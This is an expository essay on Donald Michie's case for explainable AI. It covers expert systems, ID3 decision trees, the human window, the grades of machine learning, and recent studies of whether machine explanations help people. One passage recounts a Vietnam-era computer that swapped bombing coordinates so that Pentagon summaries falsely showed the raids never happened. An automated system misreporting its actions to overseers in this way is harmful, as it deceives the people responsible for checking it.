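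This is close to Michie's own warning about cities, except that Michie placed the danger in the future. He had even included in the reading for Serbelloni a 1972 paper in which Weizenbaum objected to the habit of relying on computer scientists to protect everyone else from computers. The Serbelloni group went on to recommend more or less such reliance. In the 1980s Michie answered that advanced systems should be able to explain their reasoning, and Tebbutt accepted that this might make them better than existing computers.

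It would not have helped with Weizenbaum's most striking example, which came from the Vietnam War. As Tebbutt tells it, American aircraft bombed Cambodia illegally, and crews entered the map coordinates into a local computer. The computer identified the targets as illegitimate and replaced them with permitted ones in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. A Pentagon computer then produced summaries that appeared to prove the raids had never happened, and people believed them because they came from a computer. The Pentagon computer could have explained its summaries from the data it had. To discover the lie, somebody would have had to inspect the program that changed the coordinates. The auditors Michie had proposed in 1973 could have done that job if the air force had given them access.

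## Why did Michie insist that machines explain themselves?

Michie thought that people could not safely supervise a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and that a computer's discoveries were worth more if people could learn them. He gave both reasons in a lecture in Canterbury in April 1984, six months before *The Creative Computer* came out. In the printed version, *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) treated the ability to explain advice as essential to an expert system. A program that made good decisions but couldn't explain them might be very valuable, but he put it in "some other category".

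### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps a set of if-then rules and a separate record of the current case. It repeatedly looks for rules whose "if" part fits the record, picks one and carries out its "then" part. This may mean giving advice, asking the user a question or adding to the record.

Suppose a driver tells the program that a car won't start and its headlights are dim. Under one rule, a car with both symptoms has a flat battery, so the program adds "flat battery" to the record. That entry meets the condition of a second rule, so the program advises charging the battery. If the driver asks why, the program displays the two rules.

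Michie admitted that this kind of explanation was somewhat trivial, but he found it quite effective. It shows how the program reached its advice, but not why a flat battery dims the headlights, which a trainee mechanic would need to know. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) that William Clancey was already asking in 1983 whether a loose collection of if-then rules was good enough for teaching, or for people who had to modify rules they hadn't written.

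### What experts can't put into words

Programmers usually got the rules by interviewing an expert. Experts in chemistry, medicine and fault-finding were confident they could state what they knew, and at first the programmers believed them. But after nearly ten years, Michie reckoned that only a handful of systems were earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, a co-creator of DENDRAL, had called the slow transfer of knowledge from expert to machine the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence.

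Michie's laboratory found that the bottleneck got worse "surprisingly soon" as the skill became more complex. With harder skills, experts relied more on intuition and could state less of what they did. Michie called the results conclusive, though he gave no figures in the lecture.

Michie's solution came from watching how experts train apprentices. Experts teach mostly by presenting a carefully graded series of examples, and the apprentice works out the rules. In computer induction, a program does the apprentice's job. The expert still has to say what to measure, but Michie found that experts did this easily. They often listed measurements that turned out to be unnecessary, and the program left those out of its rules.

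The leading induction program was ID3. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, developed it after trying an exercise that Michie had set a graduate class at Stanford in 1978. ID3 produces a decision tree, which works like twenty questions, with each answer leading to another question or to a verdict. The program starts with a small working set of examples and builds a tree that classifies them all correctly. It then tries the tree on other examples, adds the ones that the tree gets wrong to the working set, discards the tree and builds a new one. A hard problem may take 19 or 20 rounds. Michie remarked that many people found discarding the tree shocking, because people prefer to patch their theories.

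In Michie's laboratory, the expert then read the rules on a screen. If she couldn't understand them or check them in her head, she could edit them or give the program more examples and let it try again.

The examples can also come from real events rather than from an expert. Helmut Braun, a student at the University of Illinois, built a system to forecast the Dow Jones share index. He trained one version on a professional forecaster's past predictions and another on the index's actual movements. Michie expected the second version to do better, because a program that copies a forecaster also copies the forecaster's mistakes. He reported that Braun received an A, but not how accurate either version was.

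### Soybeans and chess

A mid-1970s study of soybean diseases by Ryszard Michalski and colleagues at Illinois gave Michie his best evidence that induction could produce knowledge that people would use. The computer derived its rules from 307 cases, each consisting of 35 observations about a sick plant and a confirmed diagnosis of one of 19 common diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, stated his own rules in the usual way, and the researchers tried both sets on 376 new cases.

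| Rules | Accuracy | Mistakes in 376 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen's own | 83% | about 64 |
| Jacobsen's, after revision | 93% | about 26 |
| Induced by computer | over 99% | 1 |

Jacobsen worked hard on the revision, but it still fell short, so he adopted the machine's rules as his reference material. According to Michie, he was still using them in 1984. Michie concluded that a set of rules could be a valuable product even if nobody ever ran it on a computer.

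The 83% score measures what Jacobsen could put into words. He may have diagnosed real plants much better than that, and Michie didn't report how Jacobsen would have done on the 376 cases without written rules. So the study is good evidence that experts can't state all they know, but weaker evidence that the computer could diagnose soybeans better than Jacobsen could.

Quinlan's chess program had the opposite outcome. For the endgame of king and rook against king and knight, it had to recognise positions in which the side with the rook has a move that lets it capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn, whatever the reply. Chess masters can take half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

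ID3 produced a decision tree in 34 seconds from 715 example positions, each described by 49 attributes. The tree was as accurate as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months, and ran five times faster. Michie acknowledged that the 34 seconds did not include the human work of choosing the attributes. But a chess master who examined the tree could not understand it. Michie called it "a total blackout". His laboratory had the same experience with other chess problems, as did industrial colleagues working on process control and on finding faults in circuit boards.

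Michie conceded that in some applications people could put up with a black box if it worked. He worried about the complicated decisions for which programs were most in demand, such as controlling nuclear power stations or warning of a nuclear attack. His group's two-year study for the European Economic Community had found software written by hand worryingly opaque. His 1973 warning about cities had concerned systems that people built themselves, but induction could now add large amounts of cheap code that nobody had ever understood.

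Michie's remedy was to split a big problem into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary, until each had a short rule that people could read. RuleMaster, the system later used for the Space Shuttle landing rules, worked this way. Developers also used it to build WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. WILLARD had thirty modules with one rule each, derived from about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations. Michie said it compared favourably with the national forecasting centre. Another system, EARL, diagnosed faults in electrical transformers, which cost up to $1.5 million to repair or replace. It agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases.

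Both systems could explain their reasoning in full. But the tests Michie described evaluated the advice, not whether anyone understood the explanations or made better decisions because of them.

### The human window

In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, Michie (1982) considered problems for which every short program is too slow and every fast program is too large. His "human window" is the range of programs that people can follow, and it applies the same dilemma to human calculation and memory. The philosophical essay *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, explains the idea using the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

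One way to program this endgame is to give the computer the rules of chess and have it search ahead to the end of the game. The program is short, and a person can easily check that it is correct. But because of the combinatorial explosion, nobody could carry it out by hand.

Another way is to store the best move for every position. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made such a table, with about four million entries. Using it takes hardly any calculation, and anyone could look up a move in a printed copy. But a person who memorised one entry a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 23 years to learn the table, and would still not know why any of the moves was good.

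Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played against Thompson's table at a conference in Toronto in 1977. They took the queen's side, which wins in all but a few special positions. Masters can ordinarily count on beating any human opponent from there, but Berliner and Day repeatedly failed to beat the table. They wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but the table contained only positions and moves, and the program had, in Michie's words, "no conceptual interface".

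The human window lies between the search and the table. A program can divide the endgame into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and look ahead only far enough to complete the current stage. A person can remember a few rules of this kind and calculate a few moves. Michie wanted researchers to find out whether each important task had such a window and, if so, to design the program to fit inside it.

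Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs of this middle kind would also be the most efficient if memory and processing power were both scarce. The essay concedes that this is no longer so for this endgame, because any computer on sale can hold the whole table. Efficiency alone therefore won't lead programmers to write programs in the window, and a customer who wants an intelligible program has to ask for one.

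Quinlan's tree doesn't fit the theory well. It had only 177 nodes, compared with four million entries, and a person could work through its questions one at a time, but the master still found it meaningless. Apparently a program's steps must also correspond to ideas the person already has, so limits on memory and calculation don't fully define what people can follow.

Michie's practical example was a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens, where a computer controlled the rollers that squeezed hot slabs into thin sheets. When the results disappointed, the company kept human operators on hand to override the computer if something seemed about to go wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing, and at first they were tempted to interfere when it was working well. They then learned to stand back, but failed to step in when they were needed. *A Model for Intelligible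 Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1982 study that counted the Three Mile Island reactor accident among similar disasters.

### Three grades of learning

In a 1988 paper on the future of machine learning, Michie turned his demand for explanation into a standard. He distinguished three grades:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
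- **Strong:** the program also expresses what it has learned in symbols, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the data.

The matchbox machine was a weak learner. Quinlan's tree arguably qualifies as strong because it was made of symbols, but the chess master couldn't read it, which is a good reason for having the top grade. The soybean rules came closer to that grade, but nobody seems to have measured whether Jacobsen's own diagnoses improved after he studied them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) supports Michie's highest standard on the grounds that an explanation has to work for the person who receives it.

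### Do the explanations help?

The first documented test of the ultra-strong standard came thirty years later. Muggleton, who had designed RuleMaster, and colleagues used logic programs that defined family relationships. In one experiment, 78 students answered seven questions about each program. Those who worked out that a program meant "grandparent" averaged 6.6 correct answers, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 5.0. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. Better students may simply have been better at both naming the programs and answering the questions, but the result fits the lesson of Quinlan's tree.

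The same experiment bears on Michie's remedy of splitting problems up. A definition of "great-grandparent" takes eight rules if it mentions only mothers and fathers, but three if it first defines "parent". The shorter version helped in only one condition, and the effect there was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The other experiment disguised "grandparent" as a relationship between made-up chemicals. Participants could not discover the rule from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition a learning program had found. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, though the concept was very simple.

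Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players captured territory on three islands. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect, partly because adults already knew how to play. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling initial scores. Half studied example positions with the correct moves marked. The other half also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

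The results depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, people who saw the explanations did better than those who studied alone (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about 3% of the time).
- For wins in three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005).

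The short rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none. The rule for three moves has seven parts, and participants' descriptions of their play suggested that most could manage only two. Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits, much like Michie's. People must be able to learn the rule, and using it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule fails the effort test because anyone can see a winning move. The trial had 29 people in each group and used a single game, so the exact limits are uncertain, but it shows that a correct and readable rule can leave a learner worse off.

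A later study suggests that the order of teaching matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Learners did better when they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into parts, and explanations helped learners find more efficient methods. This supports Michie's remedy better than the family relationships did, although the learners received the small pieces in a planned order.

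For all these explanations, experts had to turn a program's rules into readable text. Language models might do that work more cheaply, and Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Participants learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit, where the best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half of the possible faulty parts. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. They then tried problems involving circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list, for which the same strategy works best.

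The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had started well, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than the other two groups, but this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. The language models' explanations were longer and gave even these people no advantage. Yet when Ai and colleagues had language models grade explanations, the generated ones scored higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. The models that wrote the explanations included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so newer models may do better. The grading problem is a more lasting concern, because a developer who relies on such grades could choose the explanations that teach people least.

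### Explanation in both directions

Baskar and colleagues point out that Michie assumed explanations would be symbolic. A program's internal workings can take any form as long as the person can follow the message. They also object that communication in his three grades runs only from machine to person, although the person often knows something the machine doesn't.

One of their examples is a system for detecting Covid in chest X-rays. Neural networks pick out features of the image, and a decision tree uses them to reach a diagnosis and give reasons. In one case the system's answer was "not Covid", partly because it had found little sign of cloudy patches in the lungs. A senior radiologist replied that it had failed to mention a patch in the upper right lung consistent with Covid.

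Baskar and colleagues count this explanation as intelligible because the radiologist understood it well enough to refute it. They would also count an explanation that a person confirmed or that improved the person's performance, and they apply the same conditions to what people tell machines. These conditions cover a benefit that the ultra-strong standard leaves out, since the explanation exposed a mistake even though it taught the radiologist nothing about Covid. It didn't show why the mistake happened, because the neural networks that had missed the patch gave no reasons.

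The complaint about one-way communication applies more to the 1988 grades than to Michie's own practice. In the method he described at Canterbury, the expert read the machine's rules, objected to the ones that made no sense and supplied new examples, and the machine then generated its rules again.
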